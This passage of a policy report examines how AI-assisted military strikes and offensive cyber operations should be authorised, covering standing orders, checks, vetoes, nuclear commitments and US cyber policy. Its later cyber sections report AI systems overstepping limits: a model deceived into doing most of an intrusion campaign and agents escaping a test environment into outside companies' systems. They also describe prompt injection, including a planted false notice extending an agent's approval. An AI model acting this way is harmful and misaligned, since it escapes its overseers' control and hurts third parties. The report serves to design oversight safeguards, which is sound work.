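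Better software would not resolve the objection that a person should think about those an attack may kill before it is approved. That makes the objection unusually durable, but it is hard to weigh against lives. People who approve attacks get tired, frightened and angry. If human approval led to 30 civilian deaths in a campaign and machine approval led to 10, the 20 people who would have survived under machine approval had much more at stake than whether a person had thought about them.

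No public test has shown the difference that would make that reply strong, and the published US Air Force trials did not measure civilian harm. The reply is also limited to comparing a person alone with a machine alone. If software is better than officers at noticing a clinic, a force can use it for substance checks or give it a veto, and still require an officer's approval. Human error is therefore a better reason to let machines prevent attacks than to let them approve attacks.

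The dignity argument also has consequences its supporters may not want. It requires someone to consider the person who may die, so an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds violates that requirement almost as badly as a machine does. It also gives little reason to object to a machine authorising the interception of a missile, which has no one on board.

### One flaw repeated in many attacks

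Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake when they receive the same kind of file, whereas officers make different mistakes. If human approvers have a 2% chance of wrongly approving each of 1,000 attacks, and their errors are independent, they will wrongly approve close to 20, and more than 40 would be extremely unlikely.

Now suppose a model makes no errors unless its latest update introduced a hidden flaw. The chance of a flaw is 10%, and a flaw would cause 200 wrong attacks, perhaps within a day. The average is again 0.1 × 200 = 20 wrong attacks, but nine times out of ten commanders see no errors and learn to trust the model.

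Human approvers can also fail together, as the repeated reviews of the school in Minab suggest. A company can correct every copy of a model overnight, whereas retraining thousands of officers takes years. But someone must first notice the flaw, and a force that attacks 1,000 targets a day may complete its attacks before anyone does. The force could reduce this risk by limiting how many attacks a new version may approve before people examine the results. With a limit of 50, the flawed model would cause about ten wrong attacks instead of 200.

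### Speed, and enemies who delegate

For decades, militaries have allowed machines to fire without a new human decision. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces the practice to the 1960s, when low-flying anti-ship missiles seemed too fast for human crews. The American Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, has had fully automatic tracking and targeting since the late 1970s. Russia's AK-630M and France's Crotale have similar functions. The Crotale's operator can override the sensor the software has selected, but only for a limited time.

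Anyone who argues that a machine must never trigger lethal force has to explain why Phalanx should not fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship. But defending a ship differs from most attacks because an incoming missile's speed and course identify it fairly well, there is often nobody else nearby, and a delay of a few seconds could kill the crew.

Even air defences have killed the wrong people, as in the five cases Bode studied: three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two incidents in which forces fired on their own side during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Bode's account, automation contributed to these failures by leaving operators with little to do for long periods and then only seconds to decide, using systems they did not fully understand. The cases show that a hurried human approval may protect nobody, but not that a machine should have approved the shots instead.

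Some US officials have argued that speed requires a smaller human role more generally. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in 2024 that the military could probably no longer keep a person involved in each decision an autonomous system makes. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators in 2020 that machines should do what they can, while people keep the decisions that people must make for ethical and moral reasons. His position leaves room for human authorisation, since a decision to kill is an obvious candidate for one that people should keep.

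The need for speed is a strong argument for letting an AI system issue or validate the authorisation when the target can do harm or disappear within seconds. The argument is much weaker for the launcher, because the colonel's approval adds only a few minutes.

The problem is harder when an enemy lets software authorise attacks. If enemy drones approve their own shots in two seconds while a force's drones wait two minutes for an officer, the force will lose many fights between drones. That justifies authorising such fights in advance, but not letting software approve attacks on buildings. An enemy that rushes those attacks wastes missiles and kills civilians without necessarily gaining an advantage. A commander also still has duties to civilians when the enemy ignores its own.

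A force cannot count on a treaty binding its enemies soon. The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left open whether the rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

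### Public opinion in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues tested how strongly people object to machines making life-and-death decisions, and whether that objection extends to military AI in general. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate".

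Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The others were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

Respondents in every country rated the automatic defence system lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) Support fell more sharply between systems that suggest attacks and systems that attack automatically than between the equivalent non-lethal uses.

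People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle rated the automatic system lower, but this view had almost no association with support for the six uses as a whole. The belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor. On a common statistical scale, its association with support for the automatic system was 0.74, compared with −0.17 for principled opposition.

The results suggest that governments have more public support for software that advises than for software that kills without a human decision. They are weaker evidence on whether software should approve an attack on a warehouse. The question described a defensive system and did not mention civilians, and Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive system. The survey had no question about checks or vetoes and did not cover people in active war zones, such as Ukraine. It also took place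 before the war with Iran and the strike on Minab.

### How broad a standing order can be

Much of the dispute is about whether a standing order, which a person gives once and a machine applies case by case, counts as human authorisation. The usual terms for human involvement do little to settle this. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, described a plan for the pilot of a crewed aircraft to direct a group of uncrewed ones by "calling plays", like a coach in American football. DiNapoli points out that people could describe this pilot as in, on or out of the loop, depending on where they draw it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counted someone who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

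A more useful question is what the person has decided and what is left for the machine to determine. The table shows four orders, from narrow to broad.

| Standing order | What the software has to work out | Is it still a human authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles heading for this ship during the next 12 hours | Speed and course | Yes |
| Destroy up to five rocket launchers seen firing from this empty valley tonight | Whether an object is a launcher and has fired | Yes, while the valley stays empty |
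| Destroy launchers anywhere in the province this week if fewer than three civilians are likely to die | Who is nearby and, in practice, whether their deaths are justified | Not for attacks expected to kill civilians |
| Attack whatever will weaken the enemy most, within the law | What to attack, for what purpose and at what human cost | No |

The answer is different for the province-wide order because its limit of three applies equally to every launcher. A launcher that has fired its last rocket has little military value, while one about to fire at a crowded camp has a great deal. Nobody has decided whether two deaths would be excessive for either of them, so the limit doesn't settle proportionality. The commander could fix the order by telling the software to attack only when it predicts no civilian harm and to refer every other case to a person.

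A standing order therefore remains a human authorisation if the software only has to recognise facts that the commander specified, it can do so reliably, and people still weigh any civilian harm. Software can easily measure a missile's course, but it needs context to tell whether a man carrying a tube is a fighter or a plumber, so an order to attack "fighters" is broader than it looks.

An order also becomes broader the longer it stays in force. If the chance that civilians enter the valley is 1% in any hour, the chance that they have entered is about 11% after 12 hours (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 82% after a week (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸). An order that was reasonable for one night would probably rest on a false assumption by the end of the week, even with the same wording. Commanders should set an early expiry time and make the order lapse sooner if the software detects people in the area or can no longer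 observe it.

Human subordinates often receive orders as broad as the last one in the table. A captain told to hold a bridge may have to choose what to attack and judge the harm. The captain authorises those attacks under delegated authority and must answer for them. If software receives the same order, no person makes those later decisions.

### The same model recommending and confirming

A substance check adds little protection if the model that recommended the attack also performs it. If the model has mistaken a school for a barracks, it will probably make the same mistake during the check and confirm that the attack is lawful. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A separate check that uses different evidence and catches 30 of the errors would leave 20. The same model rereading the same file might catch four and leave 46, and those 46 would appear to have passed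 two tests.

A second model may not provide an independent check, because it may have been trained on the same data or given the same faulty file. A human check can also become circular if, for example, a lawyer reads only the model's summary of a target and so tests the model's reasoning against the model's account of the facts.

An AI system can also be deceived about whether an action is authorised. A 2026 article by Burak Oktenli for West Point's Modern War Institute discusses a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers persuaded a model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise, and it then did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. Oktenli concludes that safeguards built into a system share its blind spots. An enemy who can influence what a targeting model reads may be able to corrupt both its recommendation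 and its legal check.

The checker is easiest to separate from the recommending model when it checks only the form of the authorisation. It should read the colonel's signed order directly and ignore any claim in the file that the colonel approved. For a check of substance, the force could give the checker a recent image that the recommending model has not processed, and withhold the recommendation until the checker has described the building. Staff should also test the pair by giving the recommending model a false label and measuring how often the checker flags a problem. If it almost never does, they should treat the two models' outputs as a single assessment.

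### A system that stops without authorisation

Oktenli proposes a way to enforce human authority over autonomous systems that act faster than people can supervise them. Human oversight is no safeguard if the action ends before a person can intervene, and Oktenli argues that such an action was in practice taken without authority. The article gives Oktenli's own views, not the position of West Point or the US Army.

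The proposal has three parts. A mechanism outside the AI model decides whether the system may act, preferably using hardware the model cannot control. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a fixed period for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. The system's freedom to act also depends on what the action could harm. It might gather sensor data or change position by itself, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian buildings. The possible outcomes are to act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

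If an armed drone found the rocket launcher, it could circle and film without the colonel's approval, but its weapon would stay locked until the mechanism received that approval. If the mechanism allowed 90 seconds for approval and the radio link failed, the drone would abandon the attack, whereas many supervised systems would go ahead because nobody had objected. If the launcher moved next to the block of flats, the approval would no longer match the situation and the drone would need a new one.

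This mechanism combines a form check with a limited veto. It avoids the main objection to a machine veto because it only requires a person's approval and does not judge the law. It can also accommodate Phalanx, since a captain's standing order to destroy incoming missiles could serve as the approval until the order expires.

The proposal is less convincing on two points. The mechanism relies on data about what an attack could harm, and if that data comes from a file that labels a school as a barracks, it will apply the rule for barracks. Oktenli warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful operation, which a check on each step would miss. None of the three parts, as described, keeps track of the whole sequence. A designer could limit the total number of steps or the total area covered before a person must approve more. Oktenli reports no trials, so it is unknown how often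 the mechanism would stop lawful attacks.

### The cost of wrongful blocking

Any veto will sometimes block an attack that should have gone ahead. Suppose commanders approve 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. A veto based on the substance of each attack stops 60% of the wrong ones, or 12, and mistakenly stops 3% of the 980 right ones, or about 29. Roughly seven in ten of its blocks are therefore mistakes, even though it more than halves the number of wrong attacks.

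Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong attack would kill ten civilians on average, the veto saves about 120 lives, but it would do more harm than good if the wrongful blocks led to more than about four deaths each. Blocking an attack on a fuel depot may only delay it by an hour. Blocking an attack on a launcher could lead to many deaths if its next rocket hits a town, and blocking an interception could lead to the loss of a ship.

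The calculation counts every death equally. Some commanders would give more weight to their own soldiers, while others would say that killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent a death. A force should settle these questions before it sets the sensitivity of the veto, because otherwise the engineers who configure the software will settle them.

Allowing a person to overrule the veto reduces the harm from mistaken blocks. Assaad and Dorsey argue that people must keep the authority to question or override the software's recommendations, and the case for letting them override a veto is at least as strong. But if officers learn that most blocks are mistakes, they may overrule all of them, and the 12 wrong attacks would go ahead. Requiring a second officer to examine the reason for each block would be safer.

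However, nobody should be able to overrule a form check that finds an approval is forged or has expired. The remedy is a new approval from someone entitled to give it, which takes little time if the attack is sound.

Enemies will also try to cause wrongful blocks. They could jam the radio link so that approvals never arrive, or put a false clinic on a public map. Oktenli's rule of stopping by default is especially vulnerable to jamming. A commander can prepare by giving a narrow approval before the link fails, such as for one launcher at one site within the next ten minutes. But losing the link is a good reason to stop an attack on a building that civilians may be using.

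### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

States have gone furthest in promising a human decision for nuclear weapons. Four texts set out the main commitments and demands:

- France, the United Kingdom and the United States have committed to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear weapons. The EU restated this wording at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
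- A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred US agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.
- In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).
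- In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. The text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had not made such a statement before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons. The promise therefore required little change from either government. In Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan described the principle as "a good place to start".

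The vote on the UN resolution shows that nuclear powers are cautious about going further. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reported that it passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United Nations listed France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents at the committee stage, and the United States also voted against it then, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France and the United States thus opposed a demand that resembles their own promise, possibly because the resolution covers entire command systems and links them to nuclear disarmament.

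None of these texts is a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observed in November that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The wider system of agreements is also weakening. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and the review conference ended without a consensus document.

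Governments can promise a human decision more easily for nuclear weapons than for ordinary attacks, because nuclear decisions are rarer and a mistaken launch could kill millions. A head of state might face one such decision in a lifetime, while a headquarters may face 1,000 targets in a day. Nuclear forces also have long experience with safeguards that block use by default. Many US nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. The lock checks the code but does not assess whether a war is justified.

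The wording of the promises matters. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States also covers the actions that inform it, such as detecting an attack. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how people process, verify and present the information. If software reports that 200 missiles are approaching and the president has ten minutes to respond, the president still decides, but almost entirely on information supplied by the software.

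The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard would require two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, to detect an attack separately, and an officer to examine each sensor's data before software combines them. The president would then see both findings, any disagreement between them, and the software's conclusion.

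## Authorising offensive cyber operations

An offensive cyber operation causes effects in or through computer systems outside the attacker's own networks. It might disable a radar, delete a criminal group's files or cut the power to a base. Like a missile strike, it has to be approved by someone with the authority to do so. But much of US policy on who has that authority remains secret, and one approval may have to cover hundreds of actions that nobody can list in advance. AI agents choose many of those actions themselves, which makes it harder to tell which ones the approval covers.

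### Presidential policy since 2012

President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012. The top-secret directive leaked the next year and gives an unusually full account of how a president controlled cyber operations. It based the level of approval on the expected consequences. The president had to approve any operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to cause a death, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy or the economy, or a significant response against the United States. The head of the department running the operation judged whether it met this threshold, so if a forecast missed a likely death, the decision would not have reached the president.

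Officials had to make all reasonable efforts to find out who owned the target, where it was and who else the operation could affect. Unless an exception applied, they needed consent from any country where they expected effects or where the computers they used were located. In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense or another agency head could act without the president's prior approval to stop an imminent or ongoing attack. The action had to be non-lethal and no larger or longer than the threat required.

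President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* described the old procedure as an intricate legal and policy process involving several agencies. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reported that critics said the process delayed operations needlessly, while supporters valued it as a way to consider all possible repercussions.

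The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified. PubKGroup's news digest *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported that the memorandum let the Pentagon and US Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval, and that the Biden administration had begun to review it. The public does not know which operations still go to the president.

NSPM-13 was still in use in April 2025, when Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that it had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold" (*Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). That figure describes capacity and does not show how many operations worked or how many affected someone by mistake.

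### Statutes, intelligence agencies and secrecy

The basic statute is section 394 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. The section, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, requires the Secretary of Defense to prepare forces for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so", but the approval itself has to come from elsewhere.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes two other relevant statutes. A 2012 defence act affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations when the president directs it to, under the same law and policy as attacks with physical weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2019 confirmed that the military may also operate in cyberspace outside hostilities, and classed its clandestine operations there as "traditional military activity".

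That label affects who has to sign. A covert action needs a presidential finding, normally in writing, and the government must notify the intelligence committees of Congress. Traditional military activities are exempt from both requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the armed services committees oversee them instead, however secret they are. The Pentagon must notify those committees when it uses cyber weapons and brief them every quarter. Congress may therefore learn of an operation only after it has happened.

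Cyber Command also has to coordinate with the intelligence agencies, because disrupting a network can end their ability to spy on it. One officer heads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications. Hartman told the senators that this "dual hat" forces the two staffs to work together and lets the commander act quickly while protecting intelligence sources. It also means that one person settles many of the conflicts between attacking a network and spying on it. Software can help less with this than with most checks, because it cannot warn planners about an NSA source missing from its records.

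Outsiders can read the statutes, a summary of the Pentagon's 2022 cyber strategy and the leaked text of PPD-20. NSPM-13, the full strategy and the rules of engagement for particular operations are secret. Outsiders can therefore tell roughly who can authorise an operation, but not how much expected harm sends the decision to a higher level.

The United Kingdom publishes principles for offensive cyber operations but not approval levels. In April 2023 its National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, published Responsible Cyber Power in Practice. The paper commits the force to being accountable, precise and calibrated, and describes oversight by ministers and Parliament. These principles would count against an operation whose spread nobody could predict, but they do not specify which official approves an AI agent's next step.

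### How a cyber operation differs from a strike

Unlike a missile, which can be stored until a commander needs it, a cyber operation usually depends on first getting into the target's systems, which PPD-20 warned could take "considerable time and effort". Gaining access and causing an effect are therefore often separate decisions, perhaps months apart. Approval to gain access should not count as approval to cause an effect.

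The boundary between collecting intelligence and causing effects is not always clear. PPD-20 classed an operation as intelligence collection even if it caused small effects to avoid detection. Commanders who approve "access only" should ask which changes to the target's systems they are allowing.

Cyber operations can also affect places other than the intended target, and PPD-20 noted that even subtle ones might do so. In 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and disrupted shipping, drug manufacturing and other businesses in countries that had no part in the conflict. Planners can look up a bomb's blast radius in a table, but a cyber operation may reach distant companies before nearby ones.

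The target may change while the attacker waits. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on AI and cyber warfare, points out that cyber weapons are sensitive to changes in the systems they are meant to affect, and that an enemy can copy and reuse a weapon after seeing it. If a target has a 3% chance each week of changing in a way that matters, the chance that it still matches the plan after 20 weeks is about 54% (0.97²⁰). Like an old target file, an approval based on an old description may no longer fit the target.

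The approver also has to balance speed, intensity and control. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that a gain in one of these usually reduces the others. A commander who wants a large effect by tonight is probably accepting less control over where it goes. The record supports this to some extent. Caracas briefly lost electricity as US forces entered Venezuela, so the effect came on time, but the United States was far stronger than its opponent. Russia's cyberattacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine had limited effects, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly.

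### What AI can give the approver

Software can map which services depend on the target and who uses them. Analysts would otherwise have to piece this together by searching records one at a time. But the map includes only links that someone has observed or recorded, and an area that looks empty could contain a hospital's systems. The map should therefore mark the parts of the network that nobody has examined.

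Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". Staff then test whether the model behaves as intended. Novotny's confidence is reasonable for a hospital with its own network, but less so for one that rents space on a server that analysts have listed as military.

A second product is a forecast of spread. In a very simple model, each disrupted system disrupts *r* others on average, and each of those does the same. The expected total, including the first system, is:

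*total = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

The total is two systems when *r* is 0.5, five when it is 0.8, and ten when it is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or above, the formula has no finite answer, and the disruption could continue until it runs out of connected systems. An error of 0.1 in the estimate can therefore double the expected harm. The commander should see the forecast for several plausible values of *r*, and staff should explain what would stop the spread if the estimates are wrong.

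Staff can also test an operation on a replica of the target, often called a cyber range. AI can help build the replica and run many variations in a night, but the results are only as good as the replica. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes a gap between the networks on which defensive agents train and the ones they have to protect. According to the paper, training environments often assume complete information, whereas real defenders have partial, delayed information. This problem is probably worse for an attacker's replica, because the attacker cannot inspect the enemy's whole network.

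Finally, software can compare each proposed action with the scope of authorisation, meaning the targets, effects, methods, area and time that the approval covers. Software can easily check whether a server is on the approved list and whether the time limit has passed. An approval to "disrupt military logistics" is much harder to check, because someone has to decide whether it covers, for example, the lorry drivers' payroll. Commanders who want software to enforce a limit should write it in terms that software can test.

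### When an agent's next step needs a new approval

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Before a commander approves an agent, staff can therefore list only the kinds of action it may take, whereas they can list every action of a fixed program. Dotterrer and colleagues found that recent US executive orders encouraged using AI in cybersecurity but created no new policies, laws or authorities for using it in cyber operations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities. A Senate bill, S. 4656, would cover AI for cyber operations with outside effects, but it has not become law.

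Requiring a commander to approve every action would defeat the purpose of an agent, while approving only its goal would let it choose almost everything else. A workable rule would require a new approval if any of these is true:

- The step falls outside the approved targets, effects, methods, area or time.
- The agent has found something that contradicts an assumption behind the approval.
- The step would take the total effect of the operation beyond what the commander accepted.
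- Nobody can reverse the step, and the commander has not specifically allowed it.

The total matters because steps that look harmless can add up, as Oktenli pointed out. Suppose an approval covers outages that each take the enemy six hours to repair. One outage a day would stop the service for a quarter of the time, but an agent that caused a new outage every six hours would stop it permanently. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, because an attacker who keeps ahead of the repairs can make reversible damage permanent in practice. An approval for such outages should therefore cap their number or combined length.

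A separate program that reads only signed orders should apply these rules, as with the form check on a strike. Dotterrer and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. Such models cannot reliably separate commands from ordinary text, and researchers in 2025 bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. An enemy could leave a file on a server with a false notice that headquarters has extended the approval to the whole network, and an agent that can rewrite its own limits might widen them to match.

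Agents can also exceed their limits without enemy interference. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI models, while pursuing a narrow test task, broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this and had tried to contain the models. The incident is strong evidence that a clearly limited task is not enough to keep an agent within its limits.

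The checks must be very reliable because an agent takes many steps. If a check has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each of 50 doubtful steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Referring every doubtful step to a person brings back the problem of workload. An agent that takes 600 steps an hour and refers 2% of them sends an officer 12 questions in that time, leaving five minutes for each. If the same officer supervises ten such agents, the time for each question falls to 30 seconds. The headquarters can slow the agents, assign more officers or narrow the task so that fewer doubts arise. It should not tell the agents to refer fewer doubtful steps.

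### A server shared with a hospital

The following case is invented. An enemy army schedules its fuel deliveries on a server in a commercial data centre. A general with the necessary authority approves an operation to interrupt the scheduling from 01:00 to 05:00. The approval names the server, requires that the effect be reversible, and rests on a staff assessment that only the army uses the server. An agent will carry out the operation, using access gained in an earlier one.

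At 01:20, before causing any effect, the agent finds that the server also holds the medication records of a hospital with 200 patients. The table shows how the approval applies to what the agent might do next.

| Possible next step | Does the approval cover it? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Keep observing, without changing anything | Yes, if the approval includes observation | Report the hospital and wait |
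| Interrupt the whole server as planned | The target, effect and time match, but the assessment was wrong | Hold until someone with authority decides again |
| Interrupt only the fuel scheduling | The effect is narrower, but the hospital may depend on the same parts of the machine | Hold, unless the general approved this alternative in advance and staff tested it |
| Move to the army's backup server in a neutral country | No, this is a new target in a new area | Seek a new approval, probably from a higher level |
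| Copy the patients' records to learn more | No, this is a different effect on different people | Refuse |

The second row is the most dangerous because a simple scope check would pass it. The server is on the list, the time is 01:20 and staff can reverse the interruption. The step is wrong only because the general approved it in the belief that nobody else would suffer. The approval therefore has to record that belief as a condition that the separate program can test, such as "stop if any civilian service uses this server".

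The discovery may also change who can authorise the operation. If four hours without medication records could kill a patient, the operation might have needed the president's approval under PPD-20. The general should find out whether the hospital keeps paper copies, whether a shorter interruption would delay the fuel enough, and whether another target would do. The general might then approve a 30-minute interruption to the scheduling alone, with an order to restore it at once if the hospital's records slow down, or decide that delaying the fuel is not worth the risk.

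Stopping a cyber operation can be more complicated than stopping a strike. A drone that loses its radio link can fly away and leave a building untouched, but if the agent loses contact halfway through interrupting the server, doing nothing might leave the hospital's records unavailable until morning. The original approval should therefore cover the steps to restore the server, and staff should test those steps on the replica along with the attack.

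The agent might also fail to notice the hospital. To reduce this risk, the approval could require that a tool that has not seen the server's "military" label search again for other users shortly before the operation takes effect.

### Task Force Lexington and Cyber Command's AI programme

US forces already use AI agents in cyberspace, though most of the public detail concerns defence. In August 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, revealed Task Force Lexington, a unit the command had set up in April. The unit has about ten people, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). They build agents to do the work of developers, data engineers and several kinds of analyst, and they produced trained agents in about 45 days. The command has 17 "agentic mission elements". It uses agents to search the Pentagon's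 own network for intruders every day and to play the attacker in exercises.

AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that humans are "in and on the loop as we operate, defend and attack". He said that the staff meet daily to decide which risks a human should judge and which an agent could. He added that "right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent had yet been allowed to accept risk on its own behalf.

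The statement is clear about responsibility, but it does not specify how many steps an agent takes between human decisions. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves an action beforehand, and "on the loop" that a person watches and can intervene. The two controls differ greatly if the agent works much faster than the person watching it, as Eubank said these agents do. The words "right now, today" also suggest that the arrangement could change.

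Each AI agent has a work role and a qualification record, as a soldier would, and retrains after people correct its mistakes. Retraining may fix one fault and introduce another, so earlier test results may no longer apply. An approval should therefore name the version that staff tested.

Cyber Command began earlier. Hartman told senators in 2025 that it had moved most of its AI staff into an operational unit to run 90-day pilot projects, keeping those that worked. It had already put large language models into its offensive capabilities and into the equipment its teams take abroad to search for intruders on partners' networks. The command received its first dedicated funding for AI programmes in 2026, according to Axios, and is spending part of it on trials of commercial tools. Novotny said the command was testing different levels of human oversight but would never release "a human-out-of-the-loop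 tool".

Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee in April that AI would automate work in "lower risk areas" and free people for more specialised tasks. This division makes sense if the risk of a task is judged by the consequences of getting it wrong. Omitting a hospital from a map of an enemy's network could be the most serious mistake in an operation, even though mapping may seem routine. Sutton's office oversees policy and does not command operations, so it can set such categories but relies on commanders to apply them.

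### Private companies as operators

In 2026 President Trump ordered a programme under which private US companies will carry out cyber operations for the government against foreign criminal groups. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) dates the order to 12 August. The programme belongs to law enforcement rather than the military. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), two directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

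Companies may collect information about threats from commercial clients, propose operations and carry out those that the government approves. The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The government may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

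The memorandum is unusually clear that a company must stop, limit what it keeps of any data it should not have, and notify the programme immediately if it discovers that an operation has gone beyond its scope. This rule would fit the hospital case well if someone notices the problem. But the public text does not limit how much one package may cover. A package that names one server leaves an agent little freedom, whereas one that names a criminal group and "its infrastructure" would let the company or its software choose the targets.

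The ban on operations likely to cause deaths also has a gap. An operation with a 5% chance of killing someone is not "likely" to kill, so the directors could approve 20 of them, even though together they would be more likely than not to cause at least one death. The directors could close the gap by tracking the combined risk of the packages they approve.

The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, as Just Security points out, and it requires the programme to use automation where appropriate. Just Security recommends giving agents a narrower set of targets and setting conditions before they take part, including realistic tests on cyber ranges, live monitoring, a means of shutting the agent down and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These proposals are sensible, and the tests and the means of shutdown matter most, because a written approval cannot stop an agent that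 has misunderstood it.

The plan has had a mixed reception. Jeff Gray, who leads incident response training with the US cybersecurity agency, called it "privateering for the digital age" in Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*. But he thought it strategically sound, and noted that law enforcement has long hired private firms for similar work. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* found that the plan lacks details that will decide whether it succeeds. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble of the Administration’s Cyber Operations*, doubted that large companies would accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. If Bailey is right, the work may go to smaller firms with less to lose, which would make the government's checks more important.

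### Delegation at machine speed

The case for giving AI agents wider authority starts from the limits of human staff. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyber operations have rarely been decisive because people can develop only so many targets, run only so many campaigns and replace spent tools only so fast. AI could remove those limits. Attackers are automating too. Defense One cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that AI-assisted attacks rose by 89% in 2025. Sutton argues that the first to adopt AI will gain an advantage over those who follow quickly.

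Senator Angus King made a separate argument about deterrence, telling Hartman that other countries keep attacking US networks because they never face consequences. This supports retaliating more often, but not necessarily faster. A government can retaliate a week after an attack, when it has had time to establish who was responsible. Speed matters much more while an attack is still under way and reaching more systems every minute.

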